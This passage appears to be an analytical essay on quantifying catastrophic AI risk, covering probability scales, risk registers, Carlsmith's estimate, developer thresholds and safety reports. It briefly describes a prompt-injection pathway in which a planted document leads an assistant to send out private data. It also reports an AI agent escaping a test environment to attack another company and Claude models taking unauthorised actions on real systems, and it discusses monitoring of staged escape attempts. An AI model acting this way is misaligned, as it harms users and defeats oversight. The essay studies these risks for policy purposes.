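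These rules have faults too. They can depend heavily on the end of the range with the least evidence behind it. If somebody raises the upper limit from 1% to 5%, both maximin and minimax regret switch to the advanced safeguard, even though nobody has learned that 5% is likely. Minimax regret can also reverse a preference between two options when another is added. In one of Denœux's examples, an investor prefers the second of several stocks to the fourth, but prefers the fourth to the second after another stock joins the list, even though the investor doesn't buy the new stock in either case.

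The *Hurwicz criterion* takes a weighted average of the worst and best cases, and the weight on the worst case measures the decision-maker's pessimism. In the safeguard example, the criterion favors buying the basic safeguard if the worst case gets more than about 6% of the weight. But a 6% weight here is the same as assuming a probability of 1 in 1,600, so the Bayesians are right that choosing between these two options requires something equivalent to a single probability.

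Not every decision requires a single probability. The basic safeguard has a lower expected cost than the advanced one at every probability in the range, so the government can reject the advanced one without choosing a number. It can then ask its experts whether the probability is above or below 1 in 1,600, which is easier for them to judge than the probability itself.

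## Placing catastrophic AI risk on a likelihood scale

A forecast such as "3% by 2100" is hard to compare with other risks a government plans for, because governments usually state those as a probability per year or per five years. The conversion is simple arithmetic, but AI's place on the scale depends on how wide the bands are and when the danger comes.

### Two forecasts on two scales

In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The table shows each forecast as a yearly probability, spread evenly over the 78 years it covered, and adds a hypothetical risk of 1 in 100 million a year for comparison. The last column uses bands of yearly probability that each span a factor of ten.

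| Risk | Per year | Over five years | UK likelihood score | Tenfold yearly band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' forecast | 1 in 2,600 | 0.195% | 1 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Superforecasters' forecast | 1 in 20,000 | 0.024% | 1 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Imaginary risk | 1 in 100 million | 0.000005% | 1 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |

All three events score 1 in the UK's National Risk Register, whose lowest band is "below 0.2%". If each would kill eight billion people, the expected deaths are about 3.1 million, 390,000 and 80 a year. The tenfold bands separate them. The public's two answers about AI extinction, 2% and 1 in 30 million, would also both score 1 on the UK scale, which would hide the 600,000-fold gap between them.

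The experts' forecast of 3% by 2100 only just fits in the lowest band, and a forecast of 3.1% would have scored 2. If the experts still gave 3% today, with 74 years left, the five-year figure would be 0.206%, and the score would rise to 2 even though their forecast had not changed.

The timing of the risk matters more. If all of it falls within the next ten years, the experts' figure becomes 1.5% over five years, which scores 3, and the superforecasters' becomes 0.19%, which still scores 1. On the tenfold scale, each forecast moves up one band, to about 1 in 330 a year for the experts and 1 in 2,600 for the superforecasters. If the ten dangerous years start in 2035 instead, the probability over the next five years is zero, and officials would have nothing to record yet.

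Officials would also have to decide whether an AI takeover is an accident or an attack, because the register assesses the likelihood of accidents over five years and of attacks over two. If the experts' 3% is spread evenly over the next ten years, a takeover scores 3 as an accident but 2 as an attack.

### AI in the UK's National Risk Register

The 2026 register has no such score, because the UK Government classes AI as a *chronic* risk. Its guide defines chronic risks as long-term challenges that gradually erode the economy, security or way of life. *Acute* risks, which appear on the matrix, are separate events that require an emergency response. The government's *Chronic risks analysis*, which covers 26 risks, assesses AI by a different method.

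In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that the government already covered AI as a chronic risk and pointed to a separate AI risk register at the science and technology department.

There are good reasons for this approach. AI affects many of the register's other entries, for example by making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. Whenever officials update the register, they have to show how chronic risks such as AI make acute events worse, so a separate AI entry might count the same harm twice. Loss of control might also develop slowly. The Institute for Security and Technology's interview *Q&A* (2026) argues that it probably wouldn't happen overnight. And emergency planners could do little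 about human extinction once it was under way.

But some AI disasters could be sudden. Tech Monitor reported that the government itself described the risks in 2023 as "spanning chronic and acute". *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, and the government could do the same.

A small version of a sudden AI catastrophe has already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that an AI agent had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. According to *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), the agent was reportedly outside it for a week before OpenAI noticed. The escape was a discrete event that needed an urgent response, so it fits the government's definition of an acute risk. Officials could base a worst-case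 scenario on a more destructive escape.

The House of Lords Library notes that the likelihood and impact of losing control of AI are uncertain. This uncertainty is a weak reason to leave the risk out of the register, because the register already includes a nuclear miscalculation between other countries, which is also hard to estimate. Both tournament forecasts are above the 1 in 100,000 chance per year that officials generally required for inclusion in an earlier edition.

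More than 125 UK lawmakers support a campaign to recognise superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, as a national security threat. Recognition alone would not show planners how likely the threat is. Listing it as an acute risk with a range of yearly probabilities would be more informative, and would give critics a specific estimate to dispute. Placing it on the current matrix would add little if it fell in the bottom band.

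### Finding the hazards of one AI system

A forecast for the whole world doesn't tell a developer how dangerous one particular system is. Wisakanto and colleagues adapted probabilistic risk assessment for this purpose and put their method into a spreadsheet workbook. Since they can't break a neural network down into parts with known failure rates, assessors start from four aspects of the system and its surroundings:

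- its *capabilities*, such as planning
- its *domain knowledge*, such as biology or cybersecurity
- its *affordances*, meaning the tools, access and conditions that let it act
- the *impact domains* where it could do harm, from people's health to the power grid

The workbook divides these into narrower groups and lists example hazards for each. Assessors then look for other hazards. In a *bottleneck analysis*, they imagine one aspect at its highest plausible level, hold the rest constant and ask what new harm becomes possible. They also consider harm from competence, when an AI system succeeds at something nobody wanted, and from incompetence, when it fails at something people relied on. Finally, they look for dangerous combinations. For example, good reasoning, cybersecurity knowledge and privileged network access could together allow an attack that no two of them would.

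For each hazard, the assessors write out a *risk pathway*, a chain of steps from the system to the harm. For example, an attacker might plant a document containing hidden instructions where a company's AI assistant, which saves outside documents for later use, will store it. The assistant later retrieves the document while answering a routine question, follows the instructions and sends private data to the attacker. Assessors can build the chain forwards from the system, as in an event tree, or backwards from the harm, as in a fault tree.

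They also consider how harm spreads between steps. If many hospitals adopt the same biased diagnostic model, for instance, they will all make the same mistakes.

This search is more thorough than testing a few well-known dangers, but it can't guarantee a complete list. Wisakanto and colleagues chose breadth over depth because they would rather have a "mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

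### Likelihood levels, severity levels and the report card

Assessors give each scenario a likelihood level for a chosen period, such as one or five years. They also give it one of six severity levels, which start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths. A risk table combines the two into a score from 0 to 9. The last column below shows this score for the highest severity level.

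| Likelihood level | Probability within the period | One of the paper's examples | Score with 500 million or more deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 in 10 or more | rolling a six | 9 |
| 7 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | a professional basketball player making 14 free throws in a row | 9 |
| 6 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | rolling a double six three times in a row | 8 |
| 5 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | a natural pregnancy resulting in triplets | 8 |
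| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | a random person being albino | 7 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | a royal flush on the first deal in poker | 7 |
| 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 20 heads in a row | 6 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | a dinosaur-killing asteroid in a given year | 6 |
| 0 | below 1 in a trillion | a perpetual motion machine | 0 |

The tenfold steps are a clear improvement on the UK's scale, but the table has mistakes. The chance of rolling a double six three times in a row is 1 in 46,656, so that example belongs two levels lower. The table also swaps two poker hands, putting a straight flush at level 5 and four of a kind at level 4, although four of a kind is more common. These errors matter because the examples are meant to help assessors choose a level. The table also has no level between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion, a gap of four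 orders of magnitude.

The severity levels cover deaths, financial losses, job losses and other harms, but they contain a mistake. Level 4 requires 12 million people to be out of work for at least a year, while level 5, which is supposed to be worse, requires only 15,000.

Assuming a constant rate, the experts' extinction forecast is at likelihood level 6 over five years and the superforecasters' is at level 5, but the risk table again gives both the same score, 8. Over one year, the experts' forecast scores 8 and the superforecasters' scores 7. The imaginary risk of 1 in 100 million a year scores 6 over five years, only two points below the experts' forecast, although it is about 39,000 times less likely.

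The combined score can also put risks in the wrong order. An 11% chance of 800 deaths, or 88 expected deaths, scores 7. A 1 in 1,100 chance of 400 million deaths scores only 6, even though the expected deaths are about 360,000.

The workbook produces a *report card* with the highest score in each group of aspects and the highest overall. Wisakanto and colleagues use the maximum so that many mild scenarios can't dilute a severe one. But the maximum doesn't reflect how many severe scenarios there are. If ten independent scenarios each have a 1 in 1,100 chance, the chance that at least one occurs is about 1 in 110, which is one likelihood level higher, but the report card would be the same as for a single scenario. A reader therefore needs the full matrix of scenarios, which the workbook also produces.

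### What evidence sets the level

Assessors estimate the probability of each step in a pathway, assuming the earlier steps have happened, and multiply these probabilities together. Test results can support some of these estimates. In one of the paper's examples, testers who try to break a system's safety filter succeed 30% of the time. An assessor could use this figure for the step "the attacker gets past the filter", after considering how closely the test resembles real use.

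Suppose the assessor also thinks there is a 50% chance that a dangerous group tries within five years, and a 1% chance that getting past the filter leads to a catastrophe. Multiplying these by the 30% chance of getting past the filter gives 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.01, or about 1 in 670, which is level 6. If the last figure were 0.1%, the result would be level 5. The tests measured only the filter, but the level depends mostly on the other two figures, which nobody measured. The 30% might also be misleading, because if it applies to each attempt and the attempts are independent, a group that tries ten times has a 97% chance of getting through.

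Evidence can also lower a likelihood level. If thorough tests show that a system lacks an ability the pathway requires, the assessor can give that step a very low probability. Assessors have to record their evidence, assumptions and reasoning, and which assumptions would change the result most. Although this doesn't make their guesses accurate, it lets other people find the ones that most affect the result.

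Each member of an assessment team first makes their own estimate. If the estimates differ greatly, the members compare their reasoning and revise their estimates, and the team then uses the highest revised one. This protects against complacency but pushes the results upwards. Suppose each of five assessors is equally likely to be one level too low, correct or one level too high. If their errors are independent and discussion doesn't correct them, the highest estimate is too high 87% of the time. The report card is therefore closer to a cautious upper estimate than to a best guess.

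Two teams might not give the same system the same level. Wisakanto and colleagues admit that the results "may not be perfectly reproducible" and leave measuring assessors' consistency to future studies. Risk experts who reviewed the method recommended that assessors do calibration exercises before they start. That seems wise, since even the fuel depot studies, which dealt with ordinary gauges and valves, contained many unsupported figures.

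### A reliability engineer's rating

Joe Rogero, who co-wrote the framework, took a much quicker approach in MIRI's December 2025 essay on reliability engineering. Reliability engineers look for the worst *credible* scenario. At a refinery, a reactor explosion is credible but a meteor strike isn't. Rogero chose human extinction as the worst credible scenario for AI.

Rogero considers extinction extremely likely but based the rating on a more widely shared estimate, the median from a 2023 survey of AI experts, which was 5% or 10% depending on the question's wording. An ordinary refinery risk matrix has no box for that combination of probability and consequence, so Rogero drew a larger matrix. Rogero argues that a risk of this size would halt operations at once in a mature industry.

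The essay gives several reasons not to take the comparison at face value. The survey figure is the total risk from a whole field, whereas a refinery's figure is the yearly risk from one source. The rating also leaves out the benefits of AI and the effects on future generations.

A rough calculation can correct for the difference in units. If the 5% applies to a century, it is about 1 in 1,950 a year. Divided equally among ten developers, it is about 1 in 19,500 a year each, which is lower than the roughly 1 in 10,000 that well-run oil companies accept for a single death. But this event would kill eight billion people, so each developer would be responsible for about 410,000 expected deaths a year. Using the superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 instead gives about 39,000. The corrected likelihood looks ordinary, but the risk is still far greater than an oil company would accept at a refinery.

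Rogero also estimates how far safeguards could lower the risk. An international ban on superintelligence might reduce it by a factor of 10 to 100, and a massive investment in safety research by another factor of 10. Together they would lower a 5% risk to 1 in 20,000 at best, which is still about 17 times the limit of three in a million attributed to Arthur Compton. These reductions are guesses, and multiplying them assumes that the two safeguards don't fail together, but a country that secretly broke the ban might also neglect safety research.

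The survey is three years old. Saeri and colleagues have newer figures, from late 2025, but they asked about catastrophes far smaller than extinction. Using their highest figure, 21.5% within five years, in Rogero's matrix would mean moving the risk to a much lower severity as well as a higher likelihood.

The newer figures also show that the UK's bands can hide large differences in probability when risks are high. The five AI risks that the experts rated most severe all fall between 5% and 25%, so they would score 4 for likelihood, the same as a pandemic. They would still score 4 with the study's "pragmatic" safety measures, although these nearly halve several of the probabilities.

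### Carlsmith's six steps

Some researchers estimate the risk from AI by dividing the path to catastrophe into steps. The best-known example is by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who published a *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* in 2021. Each of its six probabilities assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

1. By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan and act strategically: 65%.
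2. People have strong incentives to build and use them: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to use: 40%.
4. Some of the systems that people use do seek power, with serious effects: 65%.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power: 40%.
6. The result is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

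The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised the estimate to about 10%, and gave a range of 0.1% to 40% in a discussion of the draft. Spread evenly over the 49 years to 2070, that range becomes 0.01% to 5.1% over five years, which covers four of the UK register's five likelihood bands.

Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed even more. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* notes that their estimates differed by about six orders of magnitude, although they all used the same steps. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can easily produce such a gap. If one person gives every step 90% and another gives every step 9%, they differ tenfold on each step, but their final answers are 53% and about 1 in 2 million.

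Critics call one problem with this method the *multiple-stage fallacy*. People rarely give any step a probability close to 100%, so adding steps tends to lower the result. Six steps at 60% each multiply to less than 5%. A catastrophe might also happen without one of the steps, for instance if somebody builds a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive.

Carlsmith replied that a single overall estimate can hide how many things have to go wrong, and doubted that paths outside the six steps make up more than about half of the risk. If they made up half, the total risk would be twice the product of the six steps' probabilities, or about 10%. One forecaster in the discussion added that breaking questions into steps often improves forecasts in geopolitics, where people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events.

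*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* tries to cover more paths to catastrophe. It sorts AI catastrophes by factors such as how intense the competition is and how fast AI advances. It estimates a 12% chance of an existential catastrophe if AI reaches roughly human-level general ability by 2070. Loss of control accounts for about half of this risk, and the rest includes nuclear wars and engineered pandemics that AI makes more likely.

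The extra categories don't make the total more reliable, though, because they only divide up an initial 26% chance of any AI-related catastrophe. That figure comes mostly from forecasts on the website Metaculus, and if it were ten times too high, the 12% would be too.

### Does the average mislead?

A contest essay by Bates, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, claims that people who multiply the probabilities of several steps overestimate the danger because they ignore how uncertain each probability is. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk to estimate the probabilities of six steps similar to Carlsmith's, assuming somebody builds AI with general human-level ability. Multiplying the average answers gives an 18.7% chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI.

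Bates then had a computer pick one person's answer at random for each step, multiply the six answers and repeat this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% of them were 50% or more. The geometric mean of all the results was 1.6%. A single very low answer makes the whole product low, because none of the other answers can exceed 100%. Bates concludes that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, and that "means are misleading".

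The method comes from a study of why we have not seen any aliens. Suppose a coin toss decided whether the universe contains ten billion alien civilisations or none. The average is five billion, but half the time there would be none, so seeing none would not be surprising. So the average number of civilisations is a poor guide to the chance of seeing any.

AI risk is different because each result of the simulation is already a probability of catastrophe. As with experts who can't all be right, the overall probability is the ordinary average of the results, not the geometric mean. A government that used the geometric mean to calculate expected deaths would underestimate them and might reject a safeguard worth buying.

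The random draws don't lower the simple average. When a computer draws each step's probability independently, the average of the products equals the product of the averages, apart from sampling error, so it should still be about 18.7%. Bates acknowledges that the simple average stays close to 15%, the estimate used by the fund that ran the contest. The 1.6% comes from using a different kind of average rather than from new evidence that AI is safer.

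Mixing different people's answers can cause a separate error. Suppose one person gives all six steps 90% and another gives them all 10%. Their overall estimates are 53% and one in a million, which average about 27%. If a computer draws each step at random from either person, the average falls to 1.6%, because most draws combine high probabilities for some steps with low probabilities for others. In Bates's survey, people's direct estimates of the overall risk averaged 23.2%, somewhat above the 18.7% from multiplying the averages for each step. Mixing may explain part of the gap.

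Bates's point about the spread is still useful because a 19% risk in every possible world calls for different research than a mixture of very safe and very dangerous worlds with the same expected loss. In the mixture, it would be valuable to find out which kind of world we live in. The survey results suggest that one question to investigate is whether people could contain a misbehaving AI before it took over. Respondents who called themselves experts put the chance of failure at 76%, compared with 57% for the whole group, and that gap accounts for most of the difference between their overall estimates.

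## Probability thresholds for AI developers

Aviation regulators' limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours is a *risk threshold*, a maximum probability for a stated harm. An AI developer could adopt one, for instance by refusing to release a model that would raise the yearly chance of a terrorist attack killing over 1,000 people by more than 1 in 100,000. Most developers instead use *capability thresholds*, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. One example is the ability to help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon. Testers can check whether a model has reached such a level without estimating how likely an attack is.

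### Why developers chose capabilities

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds above which they would consider a severe risk intolerable. They could define the thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates or in other ways. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, lists twelve companies with published safety policies. Every policy METR examined for the first edition, in August 2024, used capability thresholds.

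Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that risk thresholds are better in principle than capability thresholds because they limit the harm itself. If a company sets separate capability thresholds for biology and cyberattacks, it might allow far more risk in one area than in the other without anyone noticing. But risk estimates for AI are still very unreliable, while tests of a model's abilities are much less uncertain. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies choose a risk threshold, use it to set capability thresholds, and base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

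Suppose the limit is the 1 in 100,000 a year mentioned above, and ten groups a year would try to use a model for such an attack. A model at ability level A raises each group's chance of success by 1 in 10 million, for a total of 1 in 1 million, which is within the limit. A model at level B raises each group's chance by 1 in 10,000, for a total of 1 in 1,000, which is 100 times the limit. The company should set its capability threshold between A and B, and a model at level B needs safeguards that stop at least 99% of the attempts. Testers then only have to find out which level a new model has reached. This method makes the company write down its guesses about the number of groups and their chances of success, though the threshold is still no better than those guesses.

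According to Koessler and colleagues, companies in 2024 mostly considered whether an AI ability *could* cause a disaster and paid little attention to how likely that was. This can make a threshold too lax, or too strict if few people would try to cause the disaster or society has good defences.

### What a limit would have to specify

A company also has to decide which risks count towards the limit. US regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers of a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is about the same total. An AI developer with ten equal limits, one for each type of risk, could meet them all and still create ten times the risk that one limit allows.

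Deciding what to compare the risk with is harder. When the danger already exists without AI, Koessler and colleagues prefer to limit the *marginal* risk, which is the increase that a model causes. Suppose five companies each sell a model that could help with the same attack, which has a 1% chance of happening. If any one company withdrew its model, the attackers would use another, so each company's marginal risk is close to zero. All five could pass a very strict marginal limit while together creating the whole 1%. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has to assess both its marginal risk and the overall risk in its regular Risk Reports.

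Regulators who copy a limit from another industry would still have to choose which one. In a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and the country. Regulators could instead weigh the harm against the benefits. Shipping regulators do this and measure the benefits by company revenue, but revenue would miss much of the value of, say, a scientific discovery made with AI.

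In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) also doubt that anyone can estimate the probability of rare catastrophes precisely enough to set a clear threshold. They recommend a margin of safety, and would rather have "good, not perfect" thresholds now than wait for better data. The margin might have to be very large. If an estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, a developer with a limit of 1 in 100,000 would need a best estimate of at most 1 in 10 million.

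### The EU's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, which include large-scale cyberattacks and loss of control. A code of practice from July 2025 gives them one way to comply. The code is voluntary, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu by the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter.

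A company that signs the Code has to estimate each systemic risk and compare the estimate with criteria it set in advance. CSET, the Georgetown centre that published Lohn's brief, explains that companies are supposed to release a model only if all its systemic risks are acceptable. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) summarises the requirement as "clear and measurable thresholds".

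A company can meet the Code's "measurable" requirement without stating a probability. The Code accepts estimates in words, such as "moderate", as well as in numbers, and companies define their risk tiers by what a model can do. For example, a template that METR wrote for companies illustrates an unacceptable tier for cyber offence with a model that can carry out sophisticated attacks on its own.

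Companies also choose how much risk to accept. They have to choose in advance, so they can't change the threshold after seeing a model's test results, but they can set a lenient one at the start. Two companies could both comply while accepting risks that differ a thousandfold, and if neither gives a number, outsiders couldn't tell.

### "Very low", "low" and other ratings

Anthropic has published more about its remaining risk than most developers, but in words. Its ratings of the risk from *misalignment*, meaning AI that acts on goals its developers didn't intend, changed during 2026:

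- In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of sabotage by its models as "very low but not negligible".
- In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, as "very low, but higher than for previous models".
- In June, the summary of a report on Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 gave the risk as "low". Anthropic (2026) corrected this to "very low" to match a later section.
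- In August, Anthropic raised the rating to "low".

The February summary doesn't give a probability for any of these phrases. It also uses "low" both as a rating above "very low" and as a description of all four risks in the report, three of which it rates "very low". Local officials in Staffordshire use "very low" to mean below 1 in 500 over five years and "low" to mean 1 in 500 to 1 in 100. Anthropic may have had much smaller probabilities in mind, but a reader can't tell. The June mistake shows the problem, because neither word would have looked wrong to anyone who hadn't read both passages.

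Anthropic quantifies the harm as a relative increase in probability. It is concerned about sabotage that would raise the chance of a later global catastrophe by, for example, 50% or more. Koessler and colleagues warn against using relative increases. A 50% increase adds 1.5 percentage points if the original chance was 3%, but one in two million if it was one in a million.

In the August report, Anthropic split misalignment risk into parts and treated each part as a product of three factors. It rated most of the factors in words, from "very low" to "high", so the product depends on what number each word stands for. Three "low" factors give 1 in 1,000 if "low" means 10%, but 1 in a billion if it means 0.1%.

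Anthropic says it changed "very low" to "low" because recent incidents had increased its uncertainty. In July it had reported three cases in which Claude models got into real computer systems without permission because an outside company had misconfigured a test environment. Days later, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during another test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the models were deliberately run without their cyber safeguards in all these tests. The incidents resemble the near misses that nuclear regulators record, but those regulators also calculate how likely each one was to end in a core meltdown.

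It is also unclear what the new rating changed. Anthropic had no plans to release its strongest internal model but was not broadly slowing development, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A threshold set in advance would have shown whether "low" was still acceptable.

Verbal ratings can also hide how much depends on one safeguard. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report disclosed that filters against biological weapons had been off for eleven months in 133 million exchanges with contractors. Contractors are probably much less dangerous than the general public, so this may have added little risk. But it was a hidden failure of a safeguard, and readers couldn't tell from a "very low" rating how much higher the risk would be without the filters.

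Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which underlies these reports, gives precise numbers for capabilities. One threshold is a doubling of the speed of AI progress, if automated research is a plausible cause. For risk, the policy recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that, for example, small groups won't become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe, but it gives no figure for "significantly". Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as a good assessment and would like outside bodies to judge. The first such judgements have been critical. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the February report doesn't adequately support its "very low" rating of the risk from automated research. This is a criticism of the report's argument, so the risk may still have been very low.

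OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how it meets the EU Code and a similar law in California. The framework has risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. It defines a systemic risk as a foreseeable event that could kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Britain's limit for major industrial sites also starts at 50 deaths, but it includes a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year. OpenAI's definition has no frequency, and "foreseeable" could describe a probability of 10% or one in a million.

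Google DeepMind's process sounds the most like industrial risk assessment. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* describes how the company's staff assess the inherent risk, add safeguards, assess the residual risk and then decide whether to accept it. But a company can go through all these steps without calculating anything.

In December 2025, Rogero wrote in the essay for MIRI that no major AI lab had published anything like a concrete estimate of its residual risk. Anthropic's ratings are now a partial exception because they take safeguards into account, but none of the three companies appears to have published its residual risk as a probability. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) was similarly critical of the policies behind such ratings. It scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic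 scored highest, with 34%, and the median was 18%.

### Putting numbers on AI-enabled cybercrime

Researchers have begun to calculate some AI risks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies it to cyberattacks. The researchers first estimate the harm that attackers would cause without AI. They then break an attack into parts and pair each part with an indicator of AI ability, such as a score on Cybench, a set of hacking problems.

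Nobody knows how to calculate how much a higher score affects real attacks, so the researchers ask experts. For several levels of ability, each expert gives a best guess and a range for each part, and says how confident they are in the range. The experts discuss and revise their answers, as in a Delphi study, and a computer combines the ranges by random sampling, as in a reactor assessment.

An invented example shows how the spread grows. Suppose 100 criminal groups each launch ten attacks a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million, for a total of $100 million a year. The experts then estimate how much a new AI model would multiply each figure.

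| Input | Without AI | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 100 | × 1.2 | × 1 to 2 |
| Attacks per group | 10 | × 1.5 | × 1 to 3 |
| Share that succeed | 5% | × 1.4 | × 1 to 2 |
| Loss per success | $2 million | × 1.1 | × 1 to 1.5 |
| Total yearly loss | $100 million | $277 million | $100 million to $1.8 billion |

The increase could be anything from zero to $1.7 billion. Treating the errors as independent would narrow the range, but an expert who overrates AI's effect on one input will probably overrate the others.

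The cyber study also compares estimates from language models with those from human experts. Language models are much cheaper to consult, but agreement between the two would be weak evidence that the estimates are accurate, since the models learned from much the same sources as the experts. Benchmark scores also stop being a useful indicator once AI models can solve nearly every problem in the benchmark, because the scores no longer show which model is more dangerous.

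This approach suits cybercrime because companies and police have records of attacks, ransoms and losses. It doesn't suit an AI takeover, which has never happened and so has no baseline to multiply.

### Limits on computing power

Regulators could also base thresholds on something they can measure directly. The EU already applies stricter rules to models trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Koessler and colleagues think such thresholds are useful for choosing which models to examine, but too loosely related to harm for deciding which are safe.

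A measure tied more closely to what a model can do would be more useful, but someone would still have to decide which safeguards are adequate at each level. That requires some idea of how likely a catastrophe is with those safeguards in place.

### Could a developer show that a risk is below one in a million?

Suppose a regulator requires an AI system's chance of causing a global catastrophe to be below one in a million a year, a third of the limit attributed to Arthur Compton. Testing alone can't show this, because each trial would be a year of real use and, by the rule of three, the developer would need three million trials without a catastrophe.

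The best evidence that an AI system meets a probability threshold would be that it is unable to cause a catastrophe. A chess program on an isolated computer would easily meet the threshold. Anthropic expects that the safety case for its models may at first rely heavily on what they can't do. This argument gets weaker as models become more capable, and developers then have to rely on safeguards.

Suppose a developer stages 3,000 attempts by a deliberately misaligned model to escape control, and the monitoring system catches them all. The system probably misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts of this kind. But a real attempt might differ from the staged ones, and the developer can only guess at the other figures needed to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

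| Step | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|
| The model makes a serious attempt within a year | 1% | 10% |
| The attempt is unlike the staged ones, and the monitoring misses it | 1% | 20% |
| The missed attempt causes a global catastrophe | 0.1% | 10% |
| All three | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 500 |

Attempts that resemble the staged ones add at most about 1 in 125,000 to the high figure, or 0.4% of it, so running ten times as many tests would hardly change the result. Having outsiders invent new kinds of attempt would help more, because it could lower the 20%.

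The limit falls within the range, so the developer can't claim to meet it. Arguing that the high guesses are unlikely to be right wouldn't help much. Even if they have only a 1% chance of being right and the low guesses are right otherwise, the overall probability is about 1 in 50,000, which is 20 times the limit.

The developer could honestly report that the monitoring caught all 3,000 staged attempts, that the yearly risk is probably between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 500, and that this range depends on three guesses. It should add that it has not shown the system meets the limit. The regulator would then have to either refuse permission or openly accept a weaker limit, the same choice Littlewood and Strigini described for software.

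### Would developers manipulate the numbers?

A company that could lose billions if its estimate is too high has a strong reason to find a lower one. It could do this without lying, because halving each of the three guesses in the last table would divide the result by eight, and each change would look minor. Koessler and colleagues accept that risk thresholds create this incentive and that a calculation can make a convenient answer look more plausible.

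One suggestion is for regulators to check AI companies' estimates or require the companies to use outside assessors. Companies could also assign each step to a different assessor. For a biological attack, one might estimate how much a model helps with planning and another how much it helps with obtaining the pathogen. Assessors who see only one step would find it harder to push the overall probability up or down. But whoever chooses the steps could still lower that probability by adding more of them, and assessors who work separately may miss a cause that several steps share. A regulator would therefore need to approve the list of steps before anyone estimates their probabilities.

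The incentive would also be weaker if crossing the threshold didn't automatically block a release. Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing it could instead require a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests.

A company can call almost any risk "low" and nobody can prove it wrong, so avoiding numbers doesn't prevent manipulation. If developers give numbers, a regulator could also require them to use the same analysis to predict smaller incidents, such as how often a model will take unauthorised actions on real computer systems during tests. Four such incidents with Claude models became public within a week in the summer of 2026. A developer whose analysis predicted one every ten years would have had to explain why anyone should trust its figure for catastrophes.
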